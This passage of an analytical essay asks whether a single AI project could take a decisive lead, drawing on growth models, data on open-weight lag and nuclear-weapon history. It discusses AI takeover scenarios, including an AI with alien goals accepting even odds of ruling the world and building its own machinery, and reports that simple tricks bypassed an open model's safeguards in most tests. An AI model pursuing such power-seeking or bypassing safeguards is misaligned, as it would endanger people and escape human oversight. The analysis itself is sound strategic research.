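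Trammell describes three cases. If these methods improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. An $r$ above 1 in past data is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs in this model.

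A limit on how many researchers can work productively at once would help a small leader against a large pool, because many of the pool's extra researchers would have nothing useful to do. It would hurt a leader whose main advantage is its number of AI copies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. The results would be better evidence than more historical growth rates, which come from much smaller human teams.

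### How long each cycle takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Developers design a model, train it and use it to develop the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and finds that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, the point at which capability would become infinite.

If every cycle takes at least a week, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the steps become. An asymptote requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycle time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on chips that double in speed, and each doubling halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes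 two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Eth and Davidson make a similar calculation for training. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. Ord doubts that training times could keep shrinking like this for long. Some improvement cycles, such as an AI rewriting the tools around itself, take only seconds, but they affect a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades.

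This result matters more for how fast takeoff could be than for who wins it. A lead widens whenever the more capable project has the higher percentage growth rate, with or without an asymptote. For example, the two projects in the earlier race with an exponent of 2 could improve in steps, each adding a tenth of the square of its capability per cycle. After five cycles, the leader would have gone from 2 to 8.2 and the follower from 1 to 1.8. The leader would then be about four and a half times as capable as the follower, whereas in the continuous version it would have reached infinity.

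Ord thinks growth will probably be exponential, very fast but steady, once the generation time stops shrinking. The ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's would then stop growing, though it could still be huge. If capability doubles every month, a follower six months behind on the same path is 64 times less capable. Eventually the leader would reach a ceiling, and the follower would start to catch up unless the leader had used its advantage to stop it.

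Ord's work also supports one of Thorstad's main complaints, that evidence about growth at one moment reveals little about whether it will last. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% fits a curve that never reaches infinity in finite time, even though it looks explosive. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of world population and gave an infinite population by 2026, when the actual figure is a little over 8 billion.

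Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require growth to continue for a long time. A project can outgrow its rivals with much less growth. With a growth exponent of 1.5, its lead triples after 12-fold growth, which could easily happen before it reaches any ceiling. With an exponent of 1.1, tripling the lead would take more than 10,000-fold growth, and Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth would fully apply.

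### When the loop runs through the whole economy

Assuming a fixed number of chips simplifies the calculations, but better AI would also help people design chips, build factories and earn the money to pay for both. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

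In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, in the sense of a vertical asymptote, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Ord's point about generation time is a reason not to take the asymptote literally, especially as several of these loops involve building factories. The more useful finding is that the simulation needs little automation outside software.

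In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek also find that the physical economy matters. Fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, raises growth dramatically in nearly every case. Automating research speeds up this increase but may not be enough to cause it.

Both results make fast growth more likely but reduce the chance of a single winner. The feedback loop can produce explosive growth across the whole economy even when the part inside any one company would die out on its own. The chipmakers and power companies that complete the loop can also supply that company's rivals.

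## How long can a lead in AI be kept?

A rival can buy the same chips as the leader, but it also needs the leader's discoveries, which may not be for sale. Hanson expects few important discoveries to stay secret for long. In an essay on fears about AI, he says a sudden takeoff by one system would need a huge jump in technology that improves a wide range of abilities and is kept within one project. He thinks each of these three conditions is rare, including "powerful techs that are long kept secret within one project", and the combination rarer still. He puts the probability of the whole scenario, in which the system also becomes an agent whose goals change radically without its owners noticing, at much less than 1%.

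Some of these conditions may occur together, since a very effective method of self-improvement would probably produce a large jump and improve many abilities at once. Secrecy is separate, and how long it has to last depends on how fast AI is improving.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose followers reach each level of capability a fixed time after the leader does. The leader's advantage is then

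$$\text{gap} = 2^{\,\text{lag}/\text{doubling time}}$$

A three-month lead makes the leader 1.2 times as capable as its followers if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

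Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives real numbers for this calculation. It compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Models are measured by the length of the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

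Mozilla also finds that open-weight models are improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. The formula assumes that the lag stays the same, so it would not hold if the lag shrank.

### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff with many competitors. In his model, the more discoveries a project has, the faster it makes new ones, and each project chooses which to publish and which to keep secret. The leader can use its own secret discoveries as well as everything others publish, so it always has the most to build on. It can therefore stay ahead of every rival without out-researching all of them combined. This is one of the most direct replies to the innovation-race objection.

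Kokotajlo took a slow takeoff to mean something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world, so a lead of about four months to three years might be enough in a slow takeoff. A company might protect its lead more easily than Britain, which tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, because a company has far less to guard than a whole economy and would need to guard it for only a few years. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to take over the world.

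His critics attacked nearly every step of his argument. His main example of a thirty-year lead was Germany in 1939, which he thought could have defeated the whole world of 1910. One commenter replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. Another pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from large countries. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Most of what needs explaining is how it would get through those doublings.

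Like Hall, Christiano argued that a project that won't trade falls behind projects that do. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support a project for years, as Google's parent company did for DeepMind while it was losing about a billion dollars a year. Such support works less well in a very fast-growing economy, where investors who can afford the leading project one year may be relatively poor three years later.

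Another commenter suggested selling the AI's services without revealing how the AI works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked the idea, and it answers most of Christiano's objection. OpenAI and Anthropic now do roughly this.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo says his biggest error was confusing a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. As far as he could tell, none of the critics had noticed it. Suppose the leader has hoarded 100 discoveries and its followers make 100 a year. The leader is then a year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the followers can make 100 discoveries in about five weeks, so the leader needs a hoard of 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

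He compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. This represents projects that each rely on their own discoveries. Published research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the first car's acceleration, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

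In a simplified version of his model, the leader makes a fixed share of its progress in secret and gets the rest from public research, while its followers rely on public research alone. If the secret share is 10%, the leader ends up with about 1.1 times as many discoveries as the followers (1/0.9), however fast everyone is moving.

| Leader's progress made in secret | Leader's advantage | Lag if discoveries double yearly | Lag if they double monthly |
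|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.8 months | 5 days |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 2 times | 12 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 10 times | 40 months | 3 months |

In this model, faster progress shortens the lag and leaves the leader's advantage unchanged. If the lag is fixed, as in the formula, faster progress multiplies the advantage. The leader's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether followers can shorten the lag as much as the leader speeds up its research.

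Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. That looks doubtful if the other 70% is public, because the company would have only 1.4 times as many discoveries to use as its rivals. It is more plausible if every company keeps its discoveries secret. If seven rivals then each do 10% of the research, the leader has three times as many discoveries as any one of them, though still fewer than half as many as all seven together.

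He also had in mind a company that gains control of its government through lobbying and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it. A company could do that with a fairly small lead in research, but it would be winning through politics. Christiano had already agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, and his doubts were about smaller players.

### Davidson on diffusion

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the software-explosion paper with Eth, reached a similar view about countries. He finds diffusion the only fairly convincing obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their years of rapid growth.

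He expects technology to spread partly because most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads in AI. Suppose an American company's AI shows workers in Germany how to make advanced robots in their existing factories. Germany then has those robots and any robots they build. The American government could ban the sale of such help, but American companies would lose a great deal of income and perhaps lose the business to China.

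This is a good argument about national economies, but it applies less to the lead in AI research. An AI company can help a German factory build robots without telling it how to train the AI. That knowledge can leak in other ways, though. Davidson's example is OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The announcement included a graph showing that performance improved when the model used more computing power to think, and he believes that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

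OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 matched a score a closed model had first reached 130 days earlier.

### How far behind are the followers?

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was level with a Claude model that Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

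Epoch AI averages over these ups and downs by repeating the comparison for every day in a period. It finds that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. Its test is lenient because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

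Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cybersecurity skills on short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, such as a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the 32-step attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks its successor, GLM-5.3, on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests.

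| Estimate | Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, American open-weight models only | General | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
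| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag has barely changed in almost four years. If AI has sped up the leading companies' research, a steady lag means their advantage in capability has grown. But a few months is a short time to keep a secret, which supports Hanson. One release can also change the lag a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 almost ten months behind in December 2024, a month before R1 came out.

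A lead of a few months can still be valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build such attacks too. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of the paper's tests.

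### Why the real gap may be larger

Public comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. Suppose the leader uses its best model privately for two months before releasing it. If the best follower releases its models immediately, a public lag of three months is an actual lag of five, and with monthly doublings the leader is 32 times as capable as the follower instead of 8 times. The follower may also be holding models back, so the actual lag could be longer or shorter than the public one. Epoch AI expects its own figure to be too low, partly because leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

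Epoch AI's other reason is that open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on ones with private questions. An AI doing research faces new problems, so the longer lag is probably the better guide.

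The number of chips matters too. A follower with fewer chips than the leader can run fewer copies of an equally good model, though a model that is cheaper to run makes up for some of this. On short hacking tasks, AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as good as a Claude model released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and the Claude model cost $12.50. These are prices rather than running costs, but a 45-fold difference is hard to explain by profit margins alone.

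American export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips, but they haven't stopped Chinese companies from following closely. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier and took roughly 11 times as much computing power to train, though the estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects judged that the company was "going toe to toe" with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources.

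Export controls on chips may matter more once AI does most of the research, because each extra chip then adds research labour. Davidson thinks that if anyone outgrows the rest of the world, it will most likely be the United States and its allies, by extending these controls. But that lead would belong to a bloc of countries, and export controls don't help one American company against another that buys the same chips.

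### Why the real gap may be smaller

The leader's closest rival is usually another company's closed model, not the best open-weight (downloadable) model. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The margins of error were much larger than the differences between these scores. The best open-weight model scored 152. A company could therefore be months ahead of every open-weight model but only weeks ahead of another company, or not ahead at all.

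Followers can also learn from the leader's model by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own models on the answers, a method known as distillation. This is cheaper than discovering everything from scratch, and it is hard for the leader to prevent while selling access to the public. The leader can protect its best model by keeping it private, but then it gives up the income that pays for its chips. Distillation can't start until followers have access to the model, so it shortens their lag only after a release.

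Rivals can steal a model before its release. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that, according to security experts at major AI labs, China has probably penetrated the labs already. This is second-hand, but it counts against his 2019 argument, in which he assumed that leaks would become only a little more common as research sped up. He noted then that the Soviet Union still needed years to build an atomic bomb from what its spies learned inside the American project, but an AI company that stole a finished model could start running it as soon as it had the chips.

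Stolen research methods would take longer to use, because someone has to understand them. One commenter on Kokotajlo's 2019 post doubted that a slower team could learn to use the leader's code as skilfully as the leader does within a few months. Another replied that learning should speed up along with everything else, since AI can test and adapt code automatically.

Both could be partly right. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader, with one month spent waiting for things like chips and contracts, which AI can't speed up, and two months spent on research. If AI makes research ten times faster, the lag falls to 1.2 months. With capability doubling every month, the leader would then be 2.3 times as capable as the follower, compared with 8 times if the lag had stayed at three months. Before the speedup, when capability doubled every ten months, the leader was 1.2 times as capable.

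### Secret results in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government, which is urging everyone to move to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

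Here the discoverers deliberately kept a powerful result secret, which Hanson considers rare. The case also shows that secrecy does little against a rival with similar AI. The two companies found weaknesses separately, so neither needed a leak from the other. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, where anyone with a good enough model can look for them. According to the statement, holding back research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

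The public warning also reveals to other researchers that there are weaknesses to find, and that the newer standards are not the place to look. Software fixes reveal weaknesses too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

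## What weapons development shows about single breakthroughs

Governments guard new weapons far more carefully than companies guard new products, and a country with a much better weapon has an obvious way to use it. If one breakthrough can put a single group ahead of everyone else, the history of weapons should contain examples.

A simple version of the innovation-race objection concerns weapons. A group that hopes to dominate the world by inventing better weapons has to outpace every other arms programme at once, while those programmes keep improving and copy whatever works. No group has ever conquered the world this way, so it would be surprising if a small AI project did.

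### Blacksmiths and Bond villains

Hanson comes close to making this argument, although he uses weapons mostly as images. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he imagines someone in the year 1000 who knows that "industry" is coming and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal, but not what it is. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself and waves it about in the city square, "commanding all to bow down before his terrible weapon". Real industry took thousands of inventions and needs thousands of people to run it. Hanson expects superintelligence to be similar, because doing well at most mental tasks takes thousands of good software modules. He thinks this is far more innovation than projects "of the size that made nukes or rockets" could produce.

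When Hanson debated Yudkowsky in person in 2011, he compared the lone AI to a James Bond villain and to Captain Nemo, who in the film of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* invents submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons with a few helpers on an island. Hanson said it has been very rare for any one place to have technology good enough to do "anything remotely like take over the world". But his evidence came from the spread of farming and industry, not from arms races. He said northern Europe came fairly close, but its regions depended on one another, and outsiders could copy them.

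Christiano makes a more general version of the argument in a guest section of Katja Grace's reading-group post. He writes that new technologies usually spread everywhere, though in wartime they may stay within one country or alliance. Even then, he argues, allies gain by sharing, so alliances grow until only a few sides remain. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

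One commenter objected that the team would only need to overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than those armies. He also thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, so governments were more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

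### Cortés and Pizarro

A few hundred Spaniards with better weapons conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, which had millions of people each. A commenter on the same post pointed out that this happened twice, so it was unlikely to be a fluke. Others answered that European diseases contributed heavily to the conquests and that the empires' local enemies joined the Spanish in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions.

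The conquests show that a tiny force can defeat a huge one, but Cortés and Pizarro didn't invent their weapons. Their steel, guns and ships came from centuries of work by people across Europe and Asia. The Aztecs and Incas drew on two smaller pools of innovation, which had been cut off from that very large one for thousands of years. An AI project's rivals, by contrast, read the same papers and buy the same chips. A project could reach Cortés's position by secretly doing centuries of research very quickly, but the dispute is over whether it could do that.

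Europe's later conquests had no single winner either. Kokotajlo, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, notes that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few leading nations, which kept each other in check.

### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is the hardest case for the objection. In about three years, one secret project built a weapon thousands of times as powerful by weight as any earlier explosive. No other country had one for another four years.

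The Manhattan Project was a large industrial effort that employed about 130,000 people at its peak, or roughly 0.2% of the American workforce. It cost about $2 billion at the time, which Katja Grace's *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) puts at roughly 1% of American GDP in 1943, spread over a few years. About 90% of the money went to building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, according to *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) by AI Impacts, a group that looks for historical evidence about the future of AI.

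One per cent of the economy is a lot for a single project, but a small share to have produced such a large change. AI companies now work on a similar scale. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, which is more than 2% of a year's American output, though this too is spread over several years.

Other countries then caught up one at a time. In an outline of a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong list when the first five nuclear powers held their first tests: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Britain took seven years to follow the United States even though it had taken part in the Manhattan Project, while the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, took four. Spying saved Soviet scientists a lot of trial and error, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own factories and reactors,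 which was where most of the American money had gone.

Bostrom compares several races of this kind in *Superintelligence*. As KatjaGrace summarises his examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of those following it. The best-known firsts of the Cold War show much the same range:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
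| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Full-range test of an intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

The atomic bomb has the longest gap in the table between the first country and the second. The lead also changed hands. The United States was first with the atomic and hydrogen bombs, but the Soviet Union beat it to intercontinental missiles and satellites.

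Which country tests a weapon first is a poor guide to which has more usable weapons. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that an American report claimed a "missile gap" about a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1961 the Soviet Union still had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States.

### Why the monopoly didn't become domination

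The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but at first it had very few. By AI Impacts' count, it had built nine and exploded five by the end of its 1946 tests in the Pacific, which left four.

Four atomic bombs would not have defeated the Soviet Union. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly as many people as the conventional firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier. American bombers would also have had to get past a strong Soviet air force. A commenter in the reading group guessed that Stalin would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

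Another commenter argued that the American government would probably have refused to launch an attack that gave it even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but that an AI with very different goals might accept those odds.

The shortage of bombs is a poor guide to AI. Factories produced the early bombs slowly, one after another, while the owner of a finished AI model can immediately run it on every suitable chip available. A company with a decisive new model could therefore use it at full scale within days. The company would still hold back as long as cautious people rather than the AI made the decisions.

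### A jump of 7,000 years

In 1940 the best explosive was less than twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 about 5 million times, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). AI Impacts calculates that the jump between 1940 and 1945 was worth about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

That figure is so large partly because explosives had improved so slowly. The jump was a little over eleven doublings, which would have been about eleven years of progress in a field where performance doubled every year.

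On cost, AI Impacts finds no clear jump at all. Its estimates, in 2014 dollars, are for the explosive power of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| All bombs built by 1946, including the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

These figures are rough, and the ones for ordinary explosives leave out the cost of the rest of the bomb, which makes TNT look cheaper by comparison. Even so, the early atomic bomb doesn't seem to have been a bargain. Atomic bombs became far cheaper than TNT only later.

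For a project trying to out-research the world, power per dollar matters more than power by weight. If a company builds an AI that is 1,000 times as good at research as its rivals' models but costs 1,000 times as much to run, it gets no more research per dollar than they do. The AI might still solve a problem that no number of weaker models could, as the bomb did for the American air force, but the company's total research effort would hardly change.

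### Three reasons for the jump

Christiano expects most technologies to appear first in worse versions, and he calls nuclear weapons probably the best counterexample. A comment under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes his three reasons for treating them as a special case. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, a chain reaction needs a large minimum scale, and success in war depends heavily on how much energy fits in a weapon.

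Hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on Grace's list, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram. Tritium, the weakest nuclear source, holds about 584,000, roughly 4,000 times as much, and nothing on the list falls in between. Even a badly designed nuclear weapon could therefore be far more powerful than the best chemical one.

Grace sees "no obvious analog in AI" for this gap. Developers can train models at almost any level of ability by varying the computing power, and each new model so far has usually been somewhat better than the last. A gap could still exist at a level that nobody has reached. *uncontrollable super powerful explosives*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers how someone could have made a sensible-sounding but wrong case for gradual progress before anyone knew that nuclear weapons were possible.

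Physicists did have some warning, though, because by the 1920s they had measured atomic masses precisely enough to know that nuclei held enormous amounts of energy, long before they knew how to release it. AI researchers may have a similar clue in the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts while AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts. That suggests a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't show whether it will come in one jump or many small steps.

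A lump of uranium does very little until it reaches critical mass, and then the reaction runs much faster than the people who assembled it can act. Grace points out that when Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear weapons, he means this change inside a single lump of uranium, not the jump in the power of explosives. Critical mass has a closer counterpart in AI, the point at which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The growth equation puts that point at an exponent of 1.

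In two posts a few weeks apart, Grace gave different assessments of how much critical mass explained the historical jump. In January 2015 she thought it explained very little, because scientists had discovered fission less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually over those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of normal progress every year. In February she gave it more weight, because critical mass ruled out feeble early bombs. By contrast, she noted, the first jet-powered cars were only slightly faster than the best petrol cars.

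A commenter objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible, such as the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with the power of about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Someone else replied that the important question was whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945, which neither could answer.

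A lump of uranium too small to explode is useless as a bomb, but an AI still below its threshold is already valuable if it speeds up research by 20%. Its owner can sell it, and rivals can see the feedback getting stronger and invest in their own AI. One project could still cross the threshold first, but it would probably have close competitors when it did.

In war, a bomb's explosive power relative to its weight was unusually important because an aircraft had to carry the bomb to its target. Some uses of AI are similarly all-or-nothing, such as a cyberattack, which either gets past the defences or fails. Research is less so, since a model that is 10% worse still makes discoveries.

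The United States was also willing to pay for speed because of the war. Grace notes that about half the cost of the Manhattan Project went on trying several ways of enriching uranium at once, and that later bomb programmes elsewhere cost much less. AI companies also spend heavily to be first, and followers can skip the approaches that failed. In both cases, rushing gives the leader a head start and makes it cheaper for others to catch up.

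### Is innovation lumpy?

Hanson could accept that nuclear weapons were a huge jump and still argue that such jumps are too rare to expect in AI. He calls the issue lumpiness, meaning how much of progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps.

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson uses citations to measure academic innovation. Most papers receive few citations, and the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total, a pattern he says is the same in every academic field. Studies of innovation outside universities likewise find many small improvements and an occasional bigger one. Hanson recalls a record of the best locomotive in each year since about 1800, in which the largest jumps add up to only a small part of the total improvement.

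He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but he didn't think it was larger than the lumps computing had produced from time to time over the previous 70 years.

Lumpiness matters for who wins because luck tends to even out over many small discoveries. In the 2011 debate, Hanson gave the example of a team that has thirty insights its rivals lack, while the rivals have thirty the team lacks. The team's overall advantage is then small, whereas if only one insight matters, whoever has it wins.

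This works only if making one discovery doesn't help a team make the next. Suppose two equal projects compete for a series of discoveries and share nothing. In one version, each project is equally likely to make each discovery. In the other, a project's chance of making the next discovery is proportional to how many it already has, with both starting from one. The table shows the probability that one of the projects makes at least three quarters of the new discoveries.

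| | 4 discoveries | 100 discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Each discovery is a coin toss | 63% | Less than one in a million |
| Earlier discoveries help with later ones | 80% | 51% |

When discoveries build on each other, one competitor is still quite likely to end up far ahead, even if every discovery is small. Hanson's evidence on lumpiness therefore doesn't rule out a single winner unless discoveries also leak to rivals.

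His evidence from citations is weaker than it looks. If the pattern is the same in every field, it was presumably the same in nuclear physics, where it would not have helped anyone predict the bomb. The pattern may reflect how academics cite each other more than how technology improves. The locomotive record is better evidence because it measures performance directly, but a similar record of explosives up to 1944 would also have looked smooth.

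*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to relying on trends at all. It argues that the way to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth is to work out what that much energy does, not to extend a historical growth curve. This is good advice when the mechanism is well understood, as it was for physicists who could calculate a bomb's effects before building one. Nobody can yet calculate how much research the next AI design will do, so past trends remain useful.

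Hanson also used his view of lumpiness to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In 2019 he thought it was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too late. His view of lumpiness could still be right, because many small improvements in quick succession can also produce very fast progress. He said he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

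### Weapons don't design weapons

The atomic bomb gave the United States a better weapon, and by 1949 its scientists had four years' more experience than their Soviet rivals, but the bomb didn't help them do research any faster. Each new weapon therefore started something close to a new race, which helps explain how the Soviet Union could be first with intercontinental missiles and satellites. A lead in AI research, by contrast, can carry over from one race to the next because the best current model helps build its successor.

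Shulman and Armstrong think this makes a short lead more dangerous in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. A country that is slightly behind in military drones can still deter its enemies with older weapons. But they argue that once AI speeds up research, a few months could open a gap of many technological generations. They think such a gap is far more likely than a single new weapon to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

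Military power is relative, which makes the comparison less alarming. American bombs lost much of their value when the Soviet Union tested its own, even though they were as destructive as before. Research ability doesn't cancel out this way, because a company whose AI designs better chips can still do so after a rival's AI learns to do the same. A research lead can therefore keep growing while rivals are close behind, but its owner can't dominate anyone without turning it into power that the rivals can't deter.

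Countries can also lose by selling a weapon to an enemy, while an AI company usually gains by selling to customers. In the 2011 debate, Hanson agreed that secrecy makes sense in an all-out war if a technology has strong military uses and few others. Otherwise, he thought a country usually did better by letting everyone develop the technology together. When he asked why firms don't keep more secrets, Yudkowsky replied that the National Security Agency, America's code-breaking agency, does so successfully. AI has extensive civilian uses, so by Hanson's reasoning companies should mostly share it, unless governments begin to treat it mainly as a weapon.

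Turning research into weapons also takes time. An audience member at the debate pointed out that however fast an AI thinks, it still needs mines and factories to make tanks. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could build its own faster machinery, perhaps starting with made-to-order proteins, which laboratories could already deliver within about three days. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* replies that the AI would still have to find materials, energy, buildings and permits, which would more realistically take years or even decades.

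One commenter there imagined tiny self-copying machines that take uranium from the sea and build a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Another pointed out how little uranium seawater contains. At the concentration the second commenter gave, one bomb would require the uranium from about two cubic kilometres of water, even with no waste, and a million bombs would require about half the volume of the Mediterranean.

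## Where AI has already outpaced human researchers

In 2026, AI overtook human researchers in mathematics. This was a likely field for that to happen in first, because mathematics needs no mines or factories and a computer can check many proofs without human help.

### A third of the best-known open problems

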